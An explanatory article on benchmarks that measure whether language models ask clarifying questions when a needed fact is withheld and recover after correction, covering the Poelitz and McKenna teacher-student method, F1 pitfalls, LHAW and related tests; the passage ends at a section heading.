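# Testing whether language models ask for missing information and correct their errors once they get it

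## What is tested and where the test comes from

People often give language models requests that leave out something the answer depends on. Researchers test how models respond by removing a needed fact from a task that a model can solve and recording whether the model asks for the fact, guesses or declines to answer. They then supply the fact and check whether the model reaches the right answer. The original task is the *complete version* and serves as the control. The task with the fact removed is the *withheld version*.

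Poelitz and McKenna (2025), in *Synthetic Clarification and Correction Dialogues about Data-Centric Tasks*, give the example of a question about a table from a financial report, "What was the discount rate for 2019?" Removing the last two words leaves "What was the discount rate?" If the table listed 2.9% for 2018 and 2.1% for 2019 (invented figures), the shorter question would have no single right answer, and a model could respond to it in four ways.

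The model can ask which year the user means. A *clarifying question* is a request like this from the model to the user for information the task needs. The user replies "2019", the model reads off 2.1%, and the exchange takes one extra turn.

The model can guess. If it picks the 2018 column and replies 2.9%, the user has to notice the mistake and write, unasked, that the question was about 2019. That message is a *user correction*, and the model now has to abandon a figure it has already given. Older models almost always guessed. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten of them, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and even the model that asked most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. A guess is much easier to correct when the model states its assumption, as in "Assuming you mean 2018, the rate was 2.9%." *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a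 study of agents that research a topic and write it up, sorts replies into those that ask, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap.

A model can also guess right. For example, one that always takes the latest column would correctly pick 2019. Gan, Li and colleagues (2024) still count a lucky guess as a failure in *ClarQ-LLM*, a test in which an agent has to collect details such as those of a pizza order. They argue that guessing cannot produce correct answers consistently.

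The model can decline to answer and say that the table does not settle the question. This is true but not very helpful, because the user has the missing word and the model has not asked for it. If the user thinks to add "2019", the model can still answer. Researchers disagree about how to mark a reply that declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. It accepts both this kind of reply and a clarifying question on the unanswerable ones. Poelitz and McKenna's marking instructions treat avoiding an answer as wrong.

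The model can also answer for every year, giving 2.9% for 2018 and 2.1% for 2019, so the user may not need to write "2019". This is arguably the best of the four replies when there are only two columns, but it is not the best when there are forty columns or when each figure requires a long calculation.

### Missing, ambiguous or unknown

A request is *underspecified* if it lacks information without which nobody can determine the correct answer. It is *ambiguous* if it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes the two by the stage of problem-solving at which they arise. The solver first turns the words into known quantities, relations between them and a quantity to find, and then works out that quantity. Ambiguity arises at the first stage, when the words fit more than one problem, and underspecification at the second,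 when the problem is clear but a value is missing. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The relation is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, where *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₀ is not given. There is little to misread, but the problem can't be solved without *x*₀. "Who is Ben Stone?", an example from Su and Cardie, is ambiguous but not underspecified, because several characters share the name and each reading has a complete answer.

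The discount-rate question is close to the line between underspecified and ambiguous. Its wording is clear and the year is a missing value, so on Li and colleagues' account it is underspecified. But any year in the table would complete it, so it also behaves like an ambiguous question, and much of the research calls such questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie, for instance, classify "Who was the president?" under ambiguity of time. In practice, one can check whether all the candidate answers can be listed. The discount-rate question has two, but the question about Janet's eggs has endlessly many, so the fourth kind of reply is not available for it.

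Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, argue that a missing fact is harder to notice than an ambiguity. The wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas nothing in a request marks a missing fact, and a model can assume a value without saying so. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks for agents, points out that users with complex work may not know which details a task needs, so they may not notice the gap either. The claim about ambiguity is less certain, because Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, found that many ambiguities in real search questions became apparent only after someone had read the relevant Wikipedia pages. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" seems clear until one learns that the film had its London premiere on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas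 on 16 November.

Both kinds of gap differ from a gap in the model's own knowledge or skill. If the model misreads the table or gets the arithmetic wrong, being told "2019" does not help. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) matches three causes of trouble with three remedies: look up more documents if some are missing, reason for longer if the problem is too hard, and ask the user if the request is unclear. Models from 2024 confused these causes. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the only document available is about classes in London. The model asks whether the user meant London instead of looking up more documents. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the unclear requests in the paper's test, but only 41% of the requests it called unclear actually were.

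Some questions have no answer yet, such as what the weather will be in 2050. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish these from underspecified questions, which more detail would make answerable. For example, if a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a dog, a model can't work out the dose without the dog's weight, but the owner can easily provide it.

A test of whether a model asks for missing information therefore needs gaps that the user can fill, and it needs the complete version of the task as a control. If a model also fails the complete version, its failure on the incomplete version isn't evidence of how it handles missing information.

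### The parts of a test and its scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Several benchmarks in this field use *table question answering*, in which the model receives a table, often with some surrounding text, and answers a question by looking up cells or calculating from them. The discount-rate question comes from *TAT-QA* (2021), which has 16,552 questions on 2,757 combinations of table and text from 182 real financial reports. Tables suit this kind of test because the answer is usually a number or a short phrase, which is easy to check, and a tester can trace which cells it depends on.

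In most large tests, a *simulated user* answers the tested model's questions. This is a program or second language model that has the missing information. Marking thousands of free-form replies by hand is slow, so researchers also use a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or whether a reply counts as a question. Judge models make mistakes. The one in AbstentionBench only had to decide whether a reply declined to give a definite answer, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

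A model can go wrong by not asking when a fact is missing, and by asking when nothing is. Each error has its own score. Counting at most one question per task:

$$\text{asking recall} = \frac{\text{withheld versions on which the model asks}}{\text{all withheld versions}}$$

$$\text{asking precision} = \frac{\text{withheld versions on which the model asks}}{\text{all versions, withheld or complete, on which it asks}}$$

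F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a model asks on 40 of 100 withheld versions and 10 of 100 complete versions, its asking recall is 40/100 = 0.40 and its asking precision is 40/50 = 0.80. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.64/1.20, or about 0.53. This is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average of 0.60 is, so good precision makes up less for bad recall.

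F1 can still be gamed. A model that always asks has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the F1 of the more discerning model above. Precision also depends on the mix of tasks. If there were 900 complete versions instead of 100, and the more discerning model behaved the same way, asking needlessly on a tenth of them, its precision would fall from 0.80 to 40/130, about 0.31. Two studies' precision figures are therefore comparable only if their shares of withheld versions are similar. None of the three scores depends on what the model asked, so "In which currency?" scores the same as "For which year?" even when the missing detail is the year.

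### From search engines to financial tables

The tests grew out of work on search. A search engine can answer a vague query with a page of mixed results, but a chat assistant usually gives one reply. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public challenge called ClariQ to address this problem. Entrants' systems had to rate from 1 to 4 how much a request needed clarification, then pick the most suitable clarifying question from a bank. For "What is Fickle Creek Farm", one such question was whether the user wanted its location, and the scripted user replied that they wanted to know where to buy the farm's products. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished dataset, which covers 298 search topics with 3,304 questions. Its annotators gave "What is average charitable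 donation?" a 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4. ClariQ contains no final answers, so it can't be used to check whether the user ended up with a correct one. Its automatic scoring rewarded a question if, together with the user's reply, it helped a search engine find better documents.

AmbigQA, from the same year, requires systems to answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and found that more than half were ambiguous, with an average of 2.1 distinct answers per question. A system had to list every plausible answer, each with a rewritten question that only that answer fits. They chose this format because clarifying questions would prolong the user's search. For "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" the annotators listed up to three recent seasons with their dates, so the benchmark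 requires the "answer for every year" reply. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) takes the opposite approach and pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question to ask.

*PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022) combines clarifying questions with checkable answers, using the tables of TAT-QA. Postgraduates in finance and similar subjects worked in pairs. One removed a detail from a question that had several, and the other wrote the clarifying question. For example, one removed the lease and loan receivables from "What were the write-offs of lease and loan receivables in December 2019?", and the partner asked, "Which portfolio segment are you asking about?" A person also removed the year from the discount-rate question, as Poelitz and McKenna's language model later did.

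PACIFIC has 2,757 conversations with 19,008 turns, and 2,462 of those turns (13%) call for a clarifying question. A system that asked at every turn would have a precision of 0.13 and an F1 of about 0.23, much lower than it would score on an evenly split test. But the conversations are scripted, so the user's next line is the same whatever the system asks.

In *CLAM*, short for "clarify if ambiguous", Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) replaced the script with a simulated user. Given a few labelled examples, the model first judges whether a question is ambiguous. If it is, the model writes a clarifying question, a second language model that has the full question replies, and the first model answers the original question. They tested this on 200 pairs of trivia questions, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" and the same question with "she" in place of the name. A correct answer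 earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification when the question was already clear.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 34% on average by default, 48% when it always asked, and 54% with CLAM. Without the penalty for needless questions, the last two scores are 53.5% and 54.75%. CLAM therefore beats constant asking almost entirely because it avoids needless questions, and the size of its lead depends on a penalty that Kuhn and colleagues call arbitrary.

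In all this work the gap was in the user's wording. Poelitz and McKenna also removed information from the data, deleting whole columns or single values from the table. The question "What was the discount rate for 2019?" is then complete, but the cell for 2019 is empty. Skill at spotting vague questions does not help a model here, because it has to look at the table to see the problem. Listing the other years does not answer the question, and the user has to supply a figure instead of a word.

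They also tested the case in which the model answers wrongly and the user then corrects it. CLAM had already checked the final answer after a clarifying question, but this case was new. *Recovery* means reaching the correct answer once the missing information has arrived. It is distinct from asking, since a model may ask exactly the right question and then misuse the reply, or never ask and still fix its answer as soon as the user objects.

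Asking may matter less if models recover well from a wrong guess and the user can see that the guess was wrong. Gan and colleagues consider the request "Tell me about the source of the Nile", which could mean the river or a board game of that name. When they tried it, ChatGPT simply described the river. A user who meant the game can say so in one sentence, and everyone else gets an answer sooner. But a user who wanted the 2019 discount rate and received "2.9%" cannot tell from the figure that it is for the wrong year. The model must also drop its first assumption completely. If the 2018 rate it first used remains somewhere in the revised calculation, an error known as *carry-over*, the user gets a second wrong answer that appears to have been corrected.

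## A complete test on table questions, step by step

PACIFIC relied on postgraduates to remove details from questions by hand. In March 2025, Poelitz and McKenna, of Microsoft Research, used a language model to do this instead. Their method turns any collection of table questions with known answers into a test of whether models ask for missing details and recover from errors. They carried out the whole test, from choosing the tasks to computing the final scores. They published the study under a new title, *A Teacher-Student Approach to Creating Verified Synthetic Clarification and Correction Dialogues* (Poelitz and McKenna, 2026), at a conference in May 2026. Its main conclusion was still that even larger models struggle to ask clarifying questions and use corrections.

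The *teacher* is the language model that builds the test, and the *student* is the model being tested. A task is a pair *T* = (*q*, *t*), where *q* is a question and *t* is a table. The answer depends on a piece of information *I* in *q* or *t*. In the discount-rate example, *q* is "What was the discount rate for 2019?", *t* is the table from the financial report, and *I* could be the words "for 2019" or the figure in the 2019 cell. The procedure has five steps.

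1. The student answers the complete version. If it gets the answer wrong, the task drops out.
2. The teacher removes *I* from the question or the table, which gives the withheld version.
3. The student answers the withheld version. If it still gets the answer right, the task drops out.
4. A simulated user supplies *I*, either in reply to a clarifying question or as a user correction after a wrong answer.
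5. The student answers again. If it is still wrong, the task drops out.

Every task that survives has the same history for that student: right, wrong, right. If *a* is the correct answer, *S* is the student's answer and *T* − *I* is the withheld version, then

$$S(T) = a, \qquad S(T - I) \neq a, \qquad S(T - I,\ \text{then } I) = a$$

This history is good evidence that *I* made the difference, since the first step rules out a plain lack of skill. It isn't proof, because a student whose answers change whenever the wording changes could produce the same pattern by luck. Poelitz and McKenna ran the models at a temperature of 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word. Its answer to any one prompt is then nearly repeatable, but this doesn't rule out that kind of luck, because the history contains three different prompts.

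They started with 1,000 items from TAT-QA and 1,000 from WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about tables on Wikipedia. The five student models were GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion (7B and 72B). All five date from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken them, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

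Each student's successes and failures determine which tasks are kept, so each student has its own test set. This makes the scores harder to compare than they look.

### Three jobs for one teacher

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher throughout. It removed the information, played the user and judged the answers. It was also one of the five students, so in that case it judged its own answers to a test it had prepared.

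To choose what to remove from a question, the teacher received the question and a solution written as computer code. It was told to name two pieces of information in the question that the solution needs, each essential to answering it. For removals from the table, the teacher also received the table. The code helps because a line that selects the 2019 column shows that the answer depends on the year, while a bare "2.1%" does not. But code shows only what one solution uses. If a sentence next to the table repeated the 2019 rate, deleting the cell would not make the question unanswerable. The student's failure on the withheld version guards against this, but only for that student.

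As judge, the teacher received the request, the table, the student's answer and the correct answer, then wrote an analysis ending with a verdict of correct or wrong. The instructions count avoiding an answer as wrong, so a student that responds to "What was the discount rate?" with "For which year?" fails the withheld version, and the task stays in its set. This is sensible because if the judge passed such replies, the set would lose exactly those tasks on which the student behaves best. However, "wrong" at this step covers both a student that invents an answer and one that recognizes that information is missing.

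### How well the teacher did its jobs

Poelitz and McKenna checked each of the three roles. When the teacher removed information from a table, it took out about 5% on average, which is three cells in a table with ten rows and six columns. A small gap is a better test than a large one because a student can easily notice that half a table is missing.

The simulated user did less well, at least with tables. When the missing information came from the question, its replies contained that information in over 99% of cases. When it came from the table, they contained on average only 83% of it, which is not surprising because a column of figures is harder to repeat than a phrase like "for 2019". If the teacher deletes a column of twelve figures and the simulated user gives back ten, a student that has to add up the column cannot get the right total, however well it asked. A low score on table removals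 may therefore be partly due to the simulated user's omissions. The last step of the construction removes many of these cases by keeping only tasks where the student reached the answer after the reply. But when the student later takes the test and asks in its own words, it gets a new reply, which can omit different information.

They checked the judge by calculating the correlation between its verdicts and human ratings. A correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It doesn't show how often the judge is wrong, or whether it tends to pass wrong answers or fail right ones. Failing right answers is especially harmful in this design, because if the judge fails a right answer to a withheld version, a task that should have been dropped enters the set.

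The judge's mistakes matter more when the student is good at guessing. Suppose (with invented figures) that the judge is wrong on 5% of answers and that a weak student still answers 300 of 1,000 withheld versions correctly. The judge wrongly fails 15 of those 300 and rightly fails 665 of the other 700, so about 2% of the tasks that go forward are ones the student had already answered correctly. If a strong student guesses 800 of the 1,000 correctly, the judge wrongly fails 40 and rightly fails 190, and the share of bad tasks rises to 17%. These tasks will then easily pass the final step, because the student had the answer before it received the missing information. A judge that was good enough for the models of 2024 might therefore not be good enough for a model that guesses much better.

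Even when the judge is perfect, the same filter throws out every lucky guess. Suppose a student always assumes the latest year, and 70% of users who leave out the year do mean the latest one. The assumption is then usually right in ordinary use, but it is always wrong in the student's own test set, because the filter has removed the tasks on which it was right. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns that when a test set is made up of examples that a chosen system gets wrong, absolute scores on it are meaningless as measures of what that system can do, since anybody can collect such a set against any system that makes mistakes. Poelitz and McKenna's sets are less affected, because a student can still do well on them by asking, but they don't measure how often a model's guesses are wrong in practice.

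### With and without the teacher's help

The evaluation has two stages. In the supervised stage, the teacher directs the exchange, so the student does not have to decide whether anything is missing. In the unsupervised stage, the student gets withheld and complete versions without being told which is which, and must decide whether to ask or answer. The simulated user replies to its questions and corrects its wrong answers.

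Poelitz and McKenna gave the students a chance to ask for clarification in two ways. One was a follow-up message that asked whether the student wanted to clarify anything. The other was a single prompt in which the student had to choose between asking and answering. The format made a large difference for Llama 3.1 8B, whose asking recall was 1.0 with the follow-up and 0.01 with the single prompt.

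I̶t would be hard to say from these two figures whether Llama 3.1 8B is good at noticing missing information.

Asking "do you need to clarify anything?" strongly hints that something is missing, and a small model may just agree. A single prompt contains no such hint and is closer to how people ask an assistant a question.

Qwen2.5 72B behaved differently, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.16 on TAT-QA. Out of every 100 withheld versions, it asked on 16 and went ahead without asking on the other 84. It asked only about one needless question for every 16 useful ones, so it could tell some incomplete tasks from complete ones.

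### The score for always asking

It is tempting to rank the students by F1, but constant asking can do well on that score, and not only on an evenly split test. A student that always asks has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of tasks that are withheld, *p*, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For *p* = 0.59 this gives 1.18/1.59, or 0.74. In one column of Poelitz and McKenna's results, the best F1 is 0.74 with a precision of 0.59, which implies a recall of about 1. If 59% of the tasks had information withheld, a program that replied "Could you clarify?" to every task would tie for the best F1 in that column.

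This is a general property of F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information at all gets its best expected F1 by labelling everything positive. Their argument carries over directly to asking. Suppose that *a* of the tasks are withheld, which is a share *p* of the total, and that a student with no idea which ones they are asks on *c* tasks at random. It can expect *pc* of its questions to fall on withheld versions, so

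$$\text{expected } F_1 = \frac{2pc}{a + c}$$

A student that cannot tell which tasks are missing information raises its expected F1 with every extra question, so its best strategy is to ask on every task. If 50 of 100 tasks are missing information, asking on 10 at random gives an expected F1 of 0.17, asking on 50 gives 0.50, and asking on all 100 gives 0.67.

Flach and Kull's *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* concludes that the baseline to beat is the classifier that always says yes, not one that answers at random. It also points out that any model whose precision or recall is below *p* loses to this baseline. Qwen2.5 72B had a recall of 0.16, and its F1 works out at 0.27, so it would lose to a model that always asks on any test where more than about 16% of the tasks have information withheld.

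Few people would prefer the constant asker as an assistant. If half the tasks in Qwen's test had information withheld, Qwen's scores imply that it asked needlessly on about 1.2% of the complete versions. At the same rates, on 1,000 ordinary requests of which only 50 lack something, it would ask useful questions on 8 of the 50 and needless ones on about 11 of the other 950, for an F1 of 0.23. The constant asker would catch all 50 gaps but ask 950 needless questions, for an F1 of 0.10. Qwen would now rank above the constant asker, reversing their order in the test, though neither has changed its behaviour. A table of F1 scores should therefore include the constant asker's score, 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so that readers can tell whether the top scorer has any skill.

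### What fine-tuning changed

Poelitz and McKenna also fine-tuned students, training the models further on examples. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Training ran for four passes over the data on a single graphics card.

One experiment tested the two smallest students, before and after fine-tuning, on the test sets built for the next larger model in their family. Llama 3.1 8B got the tasks that Llama 3.1 70B had selected, and Qwen2.5 7B got those that Qwen2.5 72B had selected. The last two columns give the share of correct answers after the student asked for missing information and after the user corrected the student.

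| Data and student | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct after asking | Correct after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| WikiTableQuestions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
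| The same, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| WikiTableQuestions, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Recall rose and precision fell in all four cases. On WikiTableQuestions, Qwen2.5 7B lost so much precision that its F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.49. The other three F1 scores rose, but that is weak evidence that the students had learned when to ask.

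One can check this even without knowing how many tasks were withheld, because precision and recall together set a limit on it. If a share *p* of the tasks is withheld, a student with recall *R* and precision *P* asks useful questions on a share *Rp* of all tasks and needless ones on a share *Rp*(1 − *P*)/*P*. The needless questions can't outnumber the complete versions, which make up 1 − *p* of the tasks. Rearranging gives

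$$p \leq \frac{1}{1 + R(1-P)/P}$$

For the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TAT-QA, the limit is 0.55. If the true share is at that limit, a model that always asked would score 0.71, the same as the fine-tuned model. If the share is well below the limit, the fine-tuned model still did not ask about a fair number of complete versions. Given its recall of 0.99, fine-tuning most likely taught it mainly to ask.

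The final answers improved in seven of the eight comparisons. The share of TAT-QA questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly after asking rose from 0.28 to 0.68. The training helped this model ask for the right information or use the reply, even if it did not help the model judge when it needed to ask.

The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on TAT-QA, where its accuracy after a correction fell from 0.25 to 0.19. This drop probably means very little, because the model had a recall of 0.99. It answered without asking on only one withheld version in a hundred, so the user had almost nothing to correct.

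### Comparing clarification with correction

That last figure reflects a wider problem. Such a test could help show whether a model does better when it asks first or when the user corrects it afterwards. Only the supervised stage compares the two fairly, because there both kinds of exchange start from the same pool of tasks. In the unsupervised stage, the student chooses whether to ask or guess on each task, so the two kinds of exchange cover different tasks.

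The two groups of tasks may well differ in difficulty. A student may ask when the gap is glaring, and a glaring gap is also easy to fill, so its accuracy after asking would be high because those tasks are easier. Or it may ask when it finds a task hard, which would lower its accuracy after asking. In the table's single-prompt results, the order differs between models. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B did better after asking on both datasets (0.27 against 0.25, and 0.19 against 0.13), while Qwen2.5 7B did better after being corrected (0.36 against 0.28, and 0.25 against 0.23). Because the tasks may differ in difficulty, these results don't show that Llama should ask and Qwen should guess.

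The split also changes whenever a model's recall changes. Llama 3.1 8B asked on every withheld version of its own set when given the follow-up message, so it had no answers to correct. With the single prompt, its accuracy after asking was measured on 1% of those versions.

A combined figure avoids the worst of this. If the two accuracies are shares of the withheld versions that went each way, then the share of all withheld versions that end in a correct answer is

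$$R \times (\text{accuracy after asking}) + (1 - R) \times (\text{accuracy after correction})$$

For Qwen2.5 7B on TAT-QA, this comes to 0.32 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after. For Llama 3.1 8B it rises from 0.25 to 0.34, a modest overall gain that hides the drop in its accuracy after correction. The figure measures how often the user gets the right answer in the end, but it can't show whether asking or being corrected works better. It also overstates how well guessing works, because the simulated user notices every wrong answer and a real user will miss some.

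### Students that sat different tests

Comparisons between models have a similar flaw, which comes from the first step. Each student's set contains only tasks it can solve when no information is missing. A weak student therefore gets only easy tasks, while a strong one also gets some hard ones.

Suppose (again with invented figures) that a collection has 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. The weak student solves only the easy tasks, while the strong student solves those and 400 of the hard ones. After the information is removed and then restored, both recover on 80% of the easy tasks, and the strong student also recovers on 40% of the 400 hard ones it had solved. The weak student's recovery rate is 80%, and the strong student's is (400 + 160)/900, or 62%. The strong student scores 18 points lower even though it did just as well on the easy tasks and also recovered on 160 hard ones.

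The sets are skewed further because a task stays in a student's set only if the student fails the withheld version. A student with sensible default assumptions guesses many withheld versions correctly, so its set is left with the tasks where sensible assumptions fail. A student with poor defaults also keeps the ordinary tasks.

In Poelitz and McKenna's results, Qwen2.5 7B had an asking recall of 0.22 on its own set but 0.50 on the set built for Qwen2.5 72B, far higher than the 72B model's own recall there. The larger model's tasks may have been harder for the 7B model, so that it asked because it was struggling and not because it had spotted what was missing. Liu and colleagues found that models of that period often confused difficulty with missing information. Whatever the reason, comparing a recall of 0.22 for one model with 0.16 for another means little if each comes from a different set.

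Testing every model on one model's set is only a partial solution too, because the choice of that model can change the ranking. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four standard language tests, used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy items, and compared the resulting rankings. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for every model. On one of the four tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the order of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly on a test that it had been used to filter. Those were older and smaller models doing classification, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The same mechanism still applies here, because Poelitz and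 McKenna also keep the tasks that a particular model fails.

Phang and colleagues also found that the surviving items were disproportionately ones on which human annotators had disagreed. Poelitz and McKenna's design is better protected against this problem, because if the answer key for a table question is wrong, the student will normally fail the complete version too, and the task drops out at the start.

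A simple fix is to compare models only on tasks that all of them could solve to begin with. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) does this in a different kind of test, which measures how many correct answers survive when the same questions are presented again. It includes only questions that all eight models answered correctly the first time, so every model is scored on the same set. As the paper acknowledges, this does not make the models equally capable. It also discards data. If five students each solved 80% of the complete versions and their failures were unrelated, only 33% of the tasks would remain. Failures usually overlap, so the real loss would be smaller, but the test would still be limited to tasks that the weakest student can solve.

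Another fix is to filter the items using models other than the one being tested. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) built one of their datasets by withholding a note of background knowledge from questions about databases. They kept 2,537 items on which supplying the note improved the performance of at least one reference model. Every model is then tested on the same items, and a model that guesses well doesn't end up with a smaller set. However, the filter no longer guarantees that the model under test can solve the complete version, so a failure could again come from bad arithmetic or a badly written query. To account for this, Ghoroghchian and colleagues also measure success when the model has all the missing information and when it has none, which shows how much it could gain by asking.

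Poelitz and McKenna's experiment with the next larger model's tasks suggests that anyone who already has a separate set for each student could improve the test more easily by giving every set to every student. Five students would then need 25 runs per dataset instead of five. If one student asks more often than another on all five sets, the difference is unlikely to come from which model selected the tasks.

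## Choosing what to remove and checking that it matters

Poelitz and McKenna removed details from short questions and from tables. Requests to agents are longer and contain more details that a test builder could remove. The builder has to choose which detail to remove, decide what to leave in its place, and show that the task depends on the missing detail.

### Three ways to remove a detail

*LHAW*, which researchers at Scale AI released in February 2026, compares three operations: deleting a detail, replacing it with a vague phrase, and replacing it with a generic one. In one example, an agent has to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with header cells in an exact shade of blue and all values centred. The builder removes the colour and the alignment from the instructions.

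| Version | Header cells | Cell values |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "to skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Deleted | no colour given | "in their cells" |
| Vague | "to a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic | "to an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

After the deletion, the request is only for the values to be in their cells, where they already are, and this odd instruction hints that something is missing. The vague version hardly removes the alignment, since most people would take "centered" to mean horizontally centred. It does hide the colour, but "a specific shade" implies that the user has one in mind. The generic version sounds as if the user is leaving the choice to the agent. An agent that picks a light grey has arguably followed the request, but it will fail a check for #87CEEB.

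### Which detail, and how many

*LHAW* sorts details into goals, constraints, inputs and context. A goal is what the agent should produce. "Write the summary" lacks a goal because it doesn't specify what to summarise or for whom. A constraint is a rule or limit on how the agent does the task, such as "for 2019" in the discount-rate question. "List top customers" lacks a constraint because it leaves open whether to rank them by revenue or by number. An input is the data or tool the agent should use, which is missing from "Use the latest dataset". Context is background that the user takes for granted, which is missing from "Send the report to the team".

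It is hard to remove every trace of a goal. One payroll task asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The withheld version omits the calculation, and *LHAW* expects the agent to ask what it should calculate. But the request still names both files and asks for a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". A competent agent can work out the calculation from that, so asking would waste the user's time.

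An agent's tools can also reveal a removed detail. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote ambiguous and incomplete versions of 48 agent tasks. They compared each version with the original to look for clues in the request and in the tools' names, descriptions and output. Even so, in one sales task they removed the statement of which source is authoritative but left in a tool called `task_read_primary_data`.

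Removing two details instead of one makes the test harder. *LHAW* tested five models on MCP-Atlas, a collection of tasks that require several software tools. The models completed 45–61% of tasks with one detail missing and 36–44% with two. A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. But if an agent fails when two details are missing, the test's builder can't tell which one was responsible, so the test also needs versions that remove each detail separately.

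### Proving that the removal matters

If a task follows explicit rules, a program can compute which missing facts the answer depends on. Most office requests have no such rules, so *LHAW* has a language model estimate which missing facts matter and then checks those estimates with trials.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits the request into segments, each containing one piece of information. It gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task fails if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value without being told. The segments are then ranked by

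$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The name of an output file has a criticality of 1 if the checker looks for that exact name, and a guessability of 0 because nothing else reveals it, so its priority is 1. An input file may be just as critical, but an agent can often find it by listing the folder, so its guessability and priority are both 0.5. A detail that every agent would assume anyway has a priority of 0.

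These scores are only one model's estimates, so agents then attempt each shortened request several times, usually three. Each attempt's end state is the record of which task checkpoints the agent passed. The number of successes and the number of different end states determine the request's class. The counts below are for 233 shortened requests made by deleting information from 13 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm.

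| Class | Successes | End states | Requests | Kept for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | none | any | 146 | 40 |
| Divergent | at least one | more than one | 54 | 30 |
| Benign | at least one | one | 15 | 15 |
| New task | none | one, and a judge model finds that the agents did what the shortened request says | 18 | 0 |

The agent succeeds on every attempt at a benign request, so it reliably fills in the missing information itself. Poelitz and McKenna's filter would remove these requests, but keeping them is useful because they show whether a model asks about details it could have inferred.

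The outcome-critical label is not fully reliable, at least for this dataset. Complete success was so rare on these tasks that the builders also accepted tasks on which agents passed half the checkpoints on average. None of the reference models fully solved 4 of the 13 tasks even in the complete version, so repeated failure on the versions with information removed is little evidence that the missing information mattered. The five models succeeded on 45–63% of the complete versions of the outcome-critical items, compared with 80–100% for the benign items, so the label partly reflects task difficulty. The label is more reliable for the MCP-Atlas items, because all the reference models had to solve the complete version first.

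Three attempts is also a small number, because an agent that guesses correctly 30% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The request would then count as impossible without the missing detail.

Whether an item is labeled outcome-critical also depends on the agent. On 31 outcome-critical items from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of code repairs, GPT-5.2 solved none without the missing information, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. A builder who reuses such a test with newer models should therefore repeat the trials.

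### Details the model can guess

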